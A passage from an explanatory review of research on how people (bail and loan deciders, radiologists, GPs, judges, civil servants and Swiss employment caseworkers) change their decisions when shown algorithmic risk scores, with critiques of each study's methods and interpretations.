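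In the bail setting, the score hardly changed average perceived risk but made detention decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. A ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% was 6.3 percentage points less likely to be detained, and one at 60% was 8.7 points more likely. At a perceived risk of about 42%, the probability of detention was the same with and without the score.

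Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the score had changed only beliefs. They fitted one model of how participants predicted risk and another of how they decided, with and without the score, and applied the models to 4,375 other defendants. They then combined the beliefs of people who had seen the score with the decision rule of people who had not. The change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points, from 5.6 to 7.5. The crossing point helps to explain why, because the steeper curve makes detention less likely only below it. With the score, average perceived risk was 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants, so white defendants were on average further below that point.

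The change in weighing looks better on other measures in the same simulation. If the score had changed only beliefs, detention rates and the accuracy of decisions would have stayed about the same. The change in weighing cut detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. It also raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome from 57.7% to 60.4%, counting a detention as a match if the defendant went on to miss court or be rearrested. Green and Chen rightly warn that this measure treats a decision as if it were only a prediction. Still, their general claim that changes in weighing counteracted the benefits of better predictions fits the bail results poorly, because although the racial gap widened, most of the other benefits came from the change in weighing.

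Their statement fits the loan results much better. Participants without the score overestimated the risk of default, putting it at 38.5% on average when 15.3% of the borrowers in the pool had defaulted. The score lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of applicants. The rejection rate still rose from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, although lower perceived risk would be expected to lead to many more approvals. In the regression, the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at a given perceived risk (a factor of 2.09) and had no clear effect on the slope.

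In the loan simulation, which covered 4,231 other applicants, better beliefs alone would have reduced the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in how much weight people gave to risk, the rate was 23.2%, one percentage point higher than without the score.

The participants gave no sign of noticing any change. Afterwards, Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan officer ought to value each. In the loan setting, people who had not seen the score gave the applicant's likelihood of paying an average of 41.0 points, and those who had seen it gave 39.3. In the bail setting, the averages for keeping dangerous people off the streets were 30.9 without the score and 29.9 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a separate question, people who had seen the score supported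 basing decisions on risk slightly less.

Green and Chen take this to mean that scores can change how people weigh risk without people realizing it. They may be right, but people would have given much the same answers if they had not changed how they weigh risk.

### More weight on risk, or less noise?

A score could plausibly produce the bail result without changing anyone's values. People read the same profile differently, and a score can make their beliefs about risk less erratic. More decisions then match the side of the threshold on which the perceived risk falls, as in the worked example at the start of this reference. Detention becomes less common at low risk and more common at high risk, even though nobody's threshold has moved.

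The slope of a logistic regression can't distinguish less noisy decisions from a greater concern with risk. Suppose that a person detains when w·r plus some random noise exceeds a fixed level, where r is the risk, w is the weight on it, and σ is the size of the noise. The estimated slope is proportional to w/σ, so doubling the weight on risk and halving the noise both double the slope.

The typical participant became more likely to detain than to release at a perceived risk of about 46% without the score and about 45% with it, so the threshold barely changed. This is consistent with people keeping the same values and acting on them more consistently, but they could also have given more weight to risk in a way that happened to leave the threshold almost unchanged.

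A rough calculation suggests that less erratic beliefs could explain only part of the steeper slope. If erratic beliefs were the only source of noise, the slope without the score would imply that beliefs varied around the predictors' average with a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the steeper slope with the score would imply about 21 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance would have to fall from about 0.09 to 0.04, or by nearly 0.05. Prediction quality is one minus the average squared error, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.75 means that the predictors' average squared error fell by 0.03. Even if all of that came from less erratic beliefs, it would supply only about 60% of the reduction needed.

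So less noise could explain a large part of the bail result, but probably not all of it if the deciders' beliefs were like the predictors'. Their beliefs may have differed, because predictors had a financial reason to think carefully about each estimate, while deciders were paid $3 whatever they did. If deciders without a score were more careless than predictors, there was more noise for the score to remove, and less noise could explain more of the result.

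In an appendix, Green and Chen consider the similar explanation that the score made people more confident in their estimates of risk. They accept that greater confidence would produce the bail pattern, but they reject the explanation mainly because the loan pattern is different, since greater confidence that an applicant is very safe should not make rejection more likely. This is a good argument about loans, but it does little to settle what happened in the bail setting, where the effect took another form. They also point out that deciders who saw the score did not report more confidence on a seven-point scale. But someone's beliefs can become less erratic without that person feeling surer, and self-reports are weak evidence in a study whose participants supposedly failed to notice a change in their own priorities.

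Their last reply is that the explanation hardly matters, because risk has more influence on detention either way. That is true for the defendant, but an institution deciding whether to adopt the score should care which explanation is right. If the score makes judges apply their existing thresholds more consistently, it is doing what its designers intended, but if it leads them to put more weight on risk at the expense of liberty, it has changed policy without anyone's approval.

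### Did the deciders believe the score?

Less noise cannot explain the loan result, because average perceived risk fell by 14 points and rejections did not fall. However, the assumption that deciders' beliefs about risk fell as far as predictors' did is doubtful. A predictor has to enter a percentage and may earn a bonus for accuracy, which is a good reason to copy the percentage on the screen. A decider can glance at it and go back to the applicant's income and credit score. If deciders had ignored the score entirely, the rejection rate would have stayed at around 22%, and the regression would still have shown what looked like an aversion to risk.

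Green and Chen also address this in the appendix, noting that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often when deciders saw the score. They accept that deciders may have absorbed the score less fully than predictors, but find it implausible that the same score would lower predictors' estimates of risk and raise deciders'. The argument is weaker than it looks, because about half of the applicants would be rejected more often with the score even if it had no effect on deciders. Each applicant's rejection rate rests on roughly 40 decisions with the score and 40 without, so the two rates would typically differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone.

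There is better evidence that deciders did not ignore the score. Applicants whose perceived risk fell the most also tended to have the most favourable changes in their rejection rates. Each ten-point difference in the change in perceived risk went with a 4.2-point difference in the change in rejections, compared with 2.3 points for bail. Green and Chen take these modest numbers as a sign that decisions were rather insensitive to beliefs. But the average risk estimates they borrowed from predictors have a standard error of about five points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about seven. The measured changes varied from case to case by only eight or nine points, judging by the paper's effect sizes. Most of that variation was probably sampling error, which pulls such estimates towards zero, so the true link may have been considerably stronger.

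It seems that deciders used the loan score to some extent to tell applicants apart, while their overall willingness to lend stayed the same. They may have become more averse to risk, as Green and Chen believe. Or the percentages that predictors gave without the score may have been a poor guide to the beliefs people act on. Few members of the public know how often home improvement loans go bad. Someone asked for a figure may say 38%, yet lend as though default were fairly unusual. Seeing the score would correct that figure without changing the person's sense of which applicants are bad risks. The predictors' numbers would then drop sharply while the deciders' choices barely moved, with no change in anyone's values.

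The appendix considers two other explanations. One is that the score only added noise to people's decisions. Green and Chen can dismiss this because detention fell by more than chance would explain, and decisions changed in the same direction as perceived risk. The other is that the score changed people's view of something besides risk, such as the benefit of a home improvement loan. They argue that an estimate of default risk gives nobody a reason to think a new roof is less useful. This is convincing, though they did not measure perceived benefit directly.

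Green and Chen also ran a smaller version of the bail experiment in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020 to check whether the pandemic had changed people's behaviour. Average detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 across the two runs, and the relation between perceived risk and detention did not differ noticeably. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but the repetition doesn't show how to interpret it, because both runs inferred participants' beliefs from those of other people.

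### Asking the same person for a belief and a decision

A more recent experiment recorded beliefs and decisions from the same people. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's probabilities. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave their own probability that it was present. Unless they had definitively ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Thirty-three of them read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The team judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

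The model's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them reduced the average distance between a radiologist's probability estimate and the model's by only 18%. Average accuracy did not improve. Using the account of the radiologists' reasoning that best fitted the data, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that they gave the model's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

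These participants had to state a probability every time, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. They still discounted the model heavily, which makes it more plausible that Green and Chen's decision-makers, who had neither the requirement nor the bonus, also discounted the loan score.

The radiology results also show how a change in belief can look like a change in caution. When the model put the probability of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to give higher probabilities if they saw its estimate than if they didn't, and they also made more mistaken decisions. The probabilities they gave show that their beliefs had moved in an unhelpful direction. From the decisions alone, a researcher might have suspected that the model had changed how the radiologists weighed a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

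Agarwal and colleagues explain the errors through beliefs alone. In their model, each radiologist weighs false alarms against missed diagnoses in the same way with and without AI. Researchers could in principle use their data to test Green and Chen's hypothesis more directly, by comparing how often a radiologist recommends follow-up at the same stated probability with and without AI. This comparison would be imperfect, because stating a probability each time may focus attention on risk in both conditions and hide any extra attention that the AI creates. A future experiment could ask only a random half of participants for a probability, then compare the two halves' decisions to measure the effect of asking.

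### Did the decisions get worse?

Green and Chen describe the change in how people weighed risk as harmful, since it widened a racial gap in one setting and reduced government aid in the other. These effects alone don't show that the participants decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show that people made poor decisions only if it gave them enough information to work out what a good decision would be, including a scoring rule that sets the value of each combination of decision and outcome. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about human failings, and found that only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

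The participants in the bail and loan experiment had no such rule. They knew they should balance default against equity, or public safety against liberty, but not how much weight to give each. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiment can show that the score changed decisions, but not that it made them worse. Rejecting 23% of applicants might satisfy a government that wanted to limit its losses, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to extend credit to poor households.

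The missing rule suggests another reason for the loan result. Participants who don't know exactly what the researchers want have to guess, and a default estimate on every profile is a strong hint that the task is about avoiding defaults. Hullman and colleagues warn about this kind of guesswork in general terms. If it contributed here, the effect should be smaller in an agency that tells its staff how to trade one aim against another. The homelessness experiment gives this some support, since participants largely followed a stated priority when they had one. But officials who receive a new score without guidance may make the same guess about what their managers want, and then the effect would also occur in practice.

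### Why bail and loans might differ

Green and Chen say they don't know why the score had different effects in the two settings. They conjecture that the effect depends on how much people already think about risk. Most people may see bail as largely a question of danger, so a score amplifies a concern they already have. They may see a government loan mainly as a form of help, so a score introduces a worry about default that was not prominent before.

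The experiment offers this conjecture little support. Without the score, ten more points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of a harsh decision by 1.82 in both settings, so participants seem to have responded equally to risk in each. Their stated priorities also count against the conjecture. Deciders who saw no loan score already put the likelihood of payment first, giving it 41 points out of 100, nearly twice as many as equity, the next consideration. If the conjecture is nevertheless right, the same display could strengthen an existing priority in one agency and create a new one in another, and nobody could predict its effect from the model's accuracy.

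The settings also differed in how wrong people were to begin with. The bail score changed average perceived risk by less than two points, so decisions had little room to lag behind beliefs, while the loan score changed it by 14 points. Perhaps people resist large corrections, or keep to a rejection rate that feels reasonable regardless of the risk estimates. With only two settings, the data can't distinguish these possibilities from the original conjecture. A useful test would vary the size of the correction within one setting, for instance by including some loans whose risk people overestimate and others whose risk they judge about right.

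The conjecture matters most for professionals, who have settled ideas about the purpose of their decisions before they see a score. Green and Chen think their results may apply to professionals, because judges and financial professionals have shown framing effects much like the public's in other experiments. They also expect differences, particularly where a score affects officials' professional identity and autonomy.

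## Do professionals' values and incentives shape how they use a score?

In the earlier experiments, members of the public with no stake in the outcome judged homeless households, defendants and loan applicants. Professionals have training, a settled view of what the decision is for, and a career that a bad outcome can damage, and any of these could change how a score affects their judgement. In the most direct test of values, an experiment with British general practitioners (GPs), doctors' values predicted how readily they referred patients for cancer tests, but there was no sign that values changed their response to a score. The evidence that incentives matter is better, although it comes mainly from one field trial in Swiss employment offices.

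### Doctors before and after a cancer score

GPs in England can refer patients with suspected cancer to see a specialist within two weeks, and some do this far more readily than others. In earlier research, 165 GPs judged two sets of hypothetical patients about a year apart, one with possible bowel cancer and the other with possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. Doctors who were more inclined to refer patients in one set were also more inclined to do so in the other, but their skill at telling which patients needed a referral was not consistent across the two sets. So doctors seem to have fairly stable thresholds for referral, whatever their skill.

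Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) studied what explains those thresholds in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*. They asked 200 GPs to read about nine patients with possible bowel cancer. A public risk calculator estimated the risk of cancer at 1–2% for three patients, 5–9% for three and 21–40% for three. For each patient, the GPs rated how likely they were to refer on a five-point scale and called the risk negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw the calculator's estimate, with a reminder of their own answers, and could revise both answers.

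GPs answered questions about their values only after considering all nine patients. For each level of risk, they rated the benefits and harms of referral to the patient, to the health service or society, and to themselves or their practice. They also rated how bad it would be to miss a cancer and how bad to refer someone without one, and said how many needless referrals they would accept to find one cancer.

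On average, the score lowered GPs' likelihood of referral by 0.06 points on the five-point scale and their judgement of risk by 0.14 points on the four-point scale. These averages are small partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. GPs kept their original referral answer 75% of the time. Of the 1,800 answers, 268 moved away from referral and 176 moved towards it. National guidance recommends referral when the risk is above 3%, and the share of answers that agreed with it rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, counting "uncertain" as wrong. Without the uncertain answers, the share rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, which could have been chance, so much of the improvement came from undecided doctors making up their minds.

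Values predicted referral, but the unadjusted figures overstate their role. Each extra step of perceived benefit to patients went with a 0.30-point increase in the likelihood of referral. Each step of benefit to the health service or society went with a 0.18-point increase, and each step of harm to either went with a 0.14-point decrease. Benefits and harms to the doctors themselves had no clear effect. The team matched each referral answer to the benefit rating the GP had given for that level of risk, so a patient whom the GP judged to be at high risk usually got a higher benefit rating too. With judged risk held constant, the figure for patient benefit falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

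GPs who thought a missed cancer was much worse than a needless referral referred more. In the model that includes judged risk, a GP one standard deviation above average on this measure would score about 0.15 points higher on the referral scale than a GP one standard deviation below average. Moving a patient up one risk category adds 0.56 points, nearly four times as much.

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether doctors' values predicted referral more or less strongly after the doctors saw the score. They found no evidence of a change. The links between values and referral were slightly weaker afterwards, which is the opposite of amplification, but the difference could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that values affect how readily doctors refer before they see the score, and that the score moves doctors with different values by similar amounts.

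This null result is not very strong evidence against amplification. The team chose the sample size to detect a link between values and referral, and detecting a change in that link generally takes much more data. Amplification was also unlikely for most of the patients. In the worked example at the start of this reference, an exact score gave values more influence only when the risk lay between two officials' thresholds. The median GP would accept 33 needless referrals to find one cancer, which implies a threshold of about 1 in 34, or 2.9%. A doctor would decline to refer a patient with a 5% risk only if they would accept fewer than 19 needless referrals per cancer found. Six of the nine patients were therefore probably above the threshold for most of these doctors, and an accurate score should make doctors' decisions more alike in such cases. The GPs' answers are only a rough guide to their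 thresholds, since the answers did not predict who referred more. Still, a better test would use many patients with risks between 1% and 5%.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether a score changes how much weight people give to risk, because the same doctors reported both their judgement of risk and their decision. With values and judged risk held constant, GPs were slightly more inclined to refer after seeing the score (b = 0.05). This resembles the loan experiment on a small scale, since judged risk fell but the inclination to refer did not fall as far as expected. However, the coarse four-category risk scale could explain the whole effect without any change in values. A doctor who moves a patient from medium to low probably still thinks of that patient as near the top of "low", and so refers more readily than for someone who seemed low-risk from the start.

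In an earlier experiment, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 GPs were shown 20 such patients. The score changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. According to a review, *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, these GPs were more likely to change a decision if they had underestimated the risk than if they had overestimated it. Referral thresholds could explain this difference even if cautious doctors don't trust bad news more than good news. A GP who refers at a 3% risk has no reason to change the decision on learning that a risk is 8% rather than the 30% they estimated, but does have a reason if they had estimated 1%.

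### Following the score when it agrees

Officials may also treat the same score differently depending on what they already think. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposite errors in the use of algorithms, complying too much (automation bias) and complying too little (algorithm aversion). Selective adherence means following a model's output when it agrees with one's prior view and discounting it when it does not, so it can look like either error.

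Selective adherence can be reasonable. A doctor who has good reason to think a patient is healthy also has some reason to suspect that an alarming score is wrong. To show bias, a researcher has to change something irrelevant and see whether people then give the same advice more weight.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of their three experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more when it fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction of poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an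 algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so the problem seems to lie in how people take advice generally.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Civil servants may be less prone to this bias than the public, or the scandal may have made them more alert to it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is only limited evidence that officials elsewhere would avoid the bias.

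*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and adding an explanation did not increase their trust. The trust ratings are more informative than the choices, because an officer who ignored the system would still appear to follow any recommendation that matched their intuition.

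### What judges say they do

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, concludes that judges cited risk scores when doing so eased the pressures of their job and set the scores aside when it did not. The judges described pressure to get through heavy caseloads, to protect the public while imposing as few restrictions as possible, and to avoid public criticism. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them.

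The examples involve quite different kinds of reasoning. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown goes straight to the score when there is no time to read the file, so the score replaces other evidence about risk. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also detained a low-scoring defendant whose charge involved a high-capacity gun magazine, because the tool did not account for weapons. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judges who spoke to Stevenson and Doleac described a similar use of the score as a shield.

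Esthappan argues that this selective use mainly serves to justify punitive decisions. Judges risk a scandal if they release a high-scoring defendant who then reoffends, but face no political consequences for detaining a low-scoring one. These incentives are plausible, but not all the examples are punitive, since Garcia's first decision was lenient and Hall used scores to resist a victim's demand for detention. Esthappan accepts that the interviews don't measure the effect on release. A judge who cites a score to defend a decision might have made the same decision without it.

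Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) examined sentences and attitudes in Virginia, where a tool recommends alternatives to prison, such as probation or a short jail term, for low-risk drug and property offenders. In the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave an alternative sentence to 42% of the 3,396 offenders who scored as low-risk and to 23% of those who scored higher. Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders.

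That range is partly due to chance, because Virginia had about 160 such judges and each sentenced only about 21 low-risk offenders on average. If every judge had the same 42% chance of choosing an alternative, luck alone would spread their rates from roughly 15% to 70%. The differences between the state's 31 judicial circuits are harder to attribute to chance. Their rates ran from 22% to 67%, while chance would produce a range of only about 32% to 52%.

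Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought the risk of reoffending should count in these sentences, but only about half always or almost always considered the tool's result. About a third relied primarily on their own experience. One wrote of paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match these differing attitudes to the sentences the judges imposed.

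A lack of alternatives to prison may explain more of the variation. Seven in ten judges rated the drug and mental health programmes in their area as less than adequate, and three quarters said that having more programmes would change how they sentenced. Sentencing records are consistent with this, as judges in districts with more treatment resources also imposed more alternative sentences. A judge who sends a low-scoring offender to prison may therefore believe the score and agree with its purpose, but have nowhere else to send the person.

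Accountability might also change how judges use the tool. Six in ten expected judges to impose more alternative sentences if they had to give a written reason for refusing one to a low-risk offender. Two thirds opposed such a rule, many of them worried about paperwork.

### When a prediction becomes a benchmark

A field trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg shows how a prediction can change officials' behaviour in a way their agency didn't intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 employment caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers first recorded how long they expected each client to be out of work. They then saw a model's prediction for a random half of the clients. The agency hoped they would give early support to clients at risk of long unemployment.

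Instead, caseworkers gave more attention to clients predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less. Seeing the prediction raised these clients' chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about six percentage points. They were also about seven points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months. The difference after 12 months was five points and could easily be chance, so the extra attention may mostly have helped clients who would have found work anyway to find it sooner. Caseworkers' use of sanctions, training programmes and application requirements did not follow the same pattern, so the meetings are the only evidence of extra effort.

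Employment agencies have long worried about "cream-skimming", in which staff concentrate on easy clients for quick successes. If that were the explanation, caseworkers who saw no prediction would have held more meetings with the clients they expected to find work quickly, but they did not. The table combines Arni and Körtner's estimates to show how seeing the prediction changed the chance of a second meeting, in percentage points.

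| Model's prediction | Caseworker expected 90 days or less | Caseworker expected 91–180 days | Caseworker expected over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| 91–180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| Over 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The individual figures are imprecise, but the largest increase came where the model and the caseworker both expected a short spell of unemployment.

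Arni and Körtner explain this through blame. When a client stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the client was hard to place. A short prediction makes the second excuse less believable. Suppose the model predicts m days, the caseworker expects b days without extra help, and an effort of e, between 0 and 1, reduces the expected duration to b(1 − e). If supervisors tolerate up to k times the predicted duration, the caseworker avoids blame only when b(1 − e) is no greater than km. The effort needed is therefore

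e = 1 − km/b.

Let k be 1. A caseworker who expects a case to take 100 days needs an effort of 0.2 to meet a prediction of 80 days, and no extra effort to meet one of 120. A caseworker who expects 200 days would need an effort of 0.6 to meet the 80-day prediction, and may decide that they will be blamed anyway. So the response should be strongest when the prediction is shorter than the caseworker expects but still seems achievable to them.

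This explanation fits the main pattern, but the trial did not test it directly. The model assumes that supervisors saw the predictions, and the researchers never varied whether they did. This assumption matters because formal pressure was fairly weak. In a survey of the Swiss system, 23% of caseworkers had written performance targets, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed the measures with them informally. The explanation also doesn't obviously account for the seven-point fall where both expected 91 to 180 days, unless caseworkers took time from those clients to see the easier ones.

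Greater confidence is another possible explanation. A caseworker who expects a client to find work soon, and sees the same prediction from the model, may feel surer that another meeting will help. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they have no data on which clients caseworkers thought would benefit most from help.

The predictions shifted effort in the opposite direction to the one the agency wanted. Their accuracy can't explain this, because they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own expectations.

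Concern about blame can therefore have different effects, because a low risk score gives a judge an excuse for releasing someone, while a short predicted duration takes away a caseworker's excuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but the Swiss trial suggests that accountability for outcomes can distort decisions even when nobody follows the algorithm blindly.

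### Do officials know something the model does not?

Officials often justify an override by saying they know things about the case that the model isn't given. Homelessness records from St. Louis offer some evidence on this. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel and colleagues used short decision trees to derive a few simple rules from facts such as age, sex, income and calls to the homeless hotline, and treated departures from those rules as discretion.

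When caseworkers gave households transitional housing against these rules, they tended to choose ones that would gain more from it than average. They also sent 749 households to a shelter when the rules recommended transitional housing. Pokharel and colleagues compared these households with 1,000 random groups of the same size for whom the rules also recommended transitional housing. The 749 households' average estimated gain from that housing was at the 34th percentile, well within the range of the random groups. Caseworkers were therefore good at choosing whom to give transitional housing against the rules, but there is little sign that they knew who could best do without it.

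This apparent expertise isn't strong evidence that the caseworkers had private knowledge. Pokharel and colleagues estimated the gains from recorded facts, so their measure can't directly capture the benefit of a caseworker noticing something that nobody wrote down. A more complex model using only recorded facts also predicted who received a shelter place with an AUC of 0.95, compared with about 0.77 for the best short tree. Much of what the team called discretion was therefore probably a more complicated rule about information already in the file, which a good prediction model could learn. Since these caseworkers saw no predictions, the study can't show how they would have combined their own judgement with a score.

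The Swiss trial provides more direct evidence that caseworkers had private knowledge that a model did not capture. Their expectations predicted unemployment poorly, but still better than a model with about 250 variables, and were barely correlated with the model's predictions.

### Four explanations for one decision

Suppose a judge detains a defendant with a low risk score. The judge may accept the score but regard even a small risk as too high, or may already have thought the defendant dangerous and given the score little weight. The judge may fear bad headlines if the defendant reoffends. Or the defendant may have said something in court that the model could not take into account. Court records would show the same decision in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

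| Explanation | What a study should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different values | The judge's estimate of risk falls after seeing the score, but the judge still detains |
| Different prior beliefs | The judge's estimate stays high, even when the judge has no further evidence about the case |
| Self-protection | The judge releases the defendant when nobody would learn who made the decision |
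| Private knowledge | Defendants like this one would reoffend more often than their scores suggest |

The GP experiment measured both values and beliefs in the same doctors, so it can distinguish between them. It largely removes the other two explanations, because every doctor had the same written facts and no real patient could come to harm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment isolates the influence of a teacher's ethnic background, but participants might have acted on a belief about the minority's performance or on dislike. Esthappan's judges described reasons of all four kinds, but interviews can't show which reasons changed their decisions.

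The Swiss trial comes closest to separating all four. Each caseworker had clients with and without predictions, so differences in values between caseworkers can't explain the average effect. Private knowledge is measurable because caseworkers recorded their beliefs before seeing the prediction, and the researchers could observe how long clients stayed unemployed whatever the caseworker did. The trial doesn't directly test self-protection, but a new trial could do so by showing supervisors the predictions for only a random half of the clients whose caseworkers see them. Courts could run a similar trial, but private knowledge would be much harder to measure because researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

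## Do judges decide better when they see a score?

Judges who see a risk score change some of their decisions, usually in the direction of the score, but it is much harder to show that the new decisions are better. This is partly because the changes are often too small to have a visible effect on crime, and partly because judges have aims the score leaves out. For example, a judge who is deliberately lenient to a 19-year-old will look like a poor forecaster in any study that counts only reoffending.

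### What a simulation promised

Much of the enthusiasm for risk scores in court goes back to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which Kleinberg and co-authors published in 2018. They trained a model that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was detained before trial. The 24% cut in crime mentioned at the start of this reference comes from that simulation. Stevenson and Doleac note that the simulation also suggested racial disparities could shrink.

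If judges detain some low-risk defendants and release some high-risk ones, using a model to reverse those choices can prevent crimes without detaining more people. Showing judges a score will produce the same gain only if their choices were mistakes in prediction and they then follow the score. Stevenson and Doleac found reasons to doubt both conditions in Virginia.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

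In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of using a risk score to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Virginia began using the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years.

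Judges receive a cover sheet with a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked for anyone who scores below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with offenders just above it. These people have almost the same score and should be alike in other ways, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off must come from the tick, as long as the probation officers and prosecutors who fill in the worksheets don't adjust scores to move people across it.

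Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, although fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. But the comparison measures the effect of a recommendation, not of information about risk, because people on either side of the cut-off pose nearly the same risk and a judge who wants to see the score has to look for it further back in the worksheets.

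To find the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in outcomes for eligible and ineligible offenders over the same years. The incarceration rate and average sentence for eligible offenders stayed the same. Sentences had become shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

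A rough calculation suggests that the change in who went to jail was too small to produce a visible fall in crime. The designers set the cut-off to select the 25% of eligible offenders with the lowest risk. If the tick kept 6% of them out of jail, that is 1.5 in every 100 eligible offenders, and about as many others must have gone to jail in their place. Suppose those others were 20 percentage points more likely to be convicted of a new felony than the people they replaced, and jail prevented all new felonies by those held. The reconviction rate would then fall by 0.3 points, from between 12% and 16%. Changes in sentence length would add something to this, but probably not enough to make the effect easy to detect.

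Stevenson and Doleac considered whether jail might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend later, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. In their data, however, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. They also asked whether the tool was too weak. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both it and the official score could sort many defendants by risk.

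Some of the response to the tool may have come from prosecutors rather than judges, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and the worksheets are ready in time for plea negotiations.

A separate tool for sex offenders could raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with higher scores, but could not lower the range. Offenders just above a cut-off got 34% longer sentences. Yet for people convicted of rape, incarceration rates and sentences fell overall after the tool was introduced, because shorter sentences for low scorers outweighed the longer ones for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. If so, the tool amplified a preference for leniency that judges had been holding back for fear of a scandal.

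### Is leniency towards the young a mistake?

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people get high scores, but Virginia's judges were systematically lenient to them. After Virginia adopted the nonviolent tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

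Judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend. Or they may have known the risk and thought that a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft. Stevenson and Doleac favour the second explanation, because courts have long treated young people as less to blame and so deserving of lighter sentences. Sentencing law allows judges to consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk.

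The gap between 4 points and 15 is weaker evidence of special concern for the young than it looks, because judges followed the tool only loosely for everyone. A judge who gave every recommendation a quarter of its full weight would produce about the same gap. Judges were also more lenient to young defendants than to older ones with the same recorded risk, which is better evidence. But this still doesn't show what the judges believed. They may have been lenient because they thought, perhaps wrongly, that most young thieves stop stealing as they get older.

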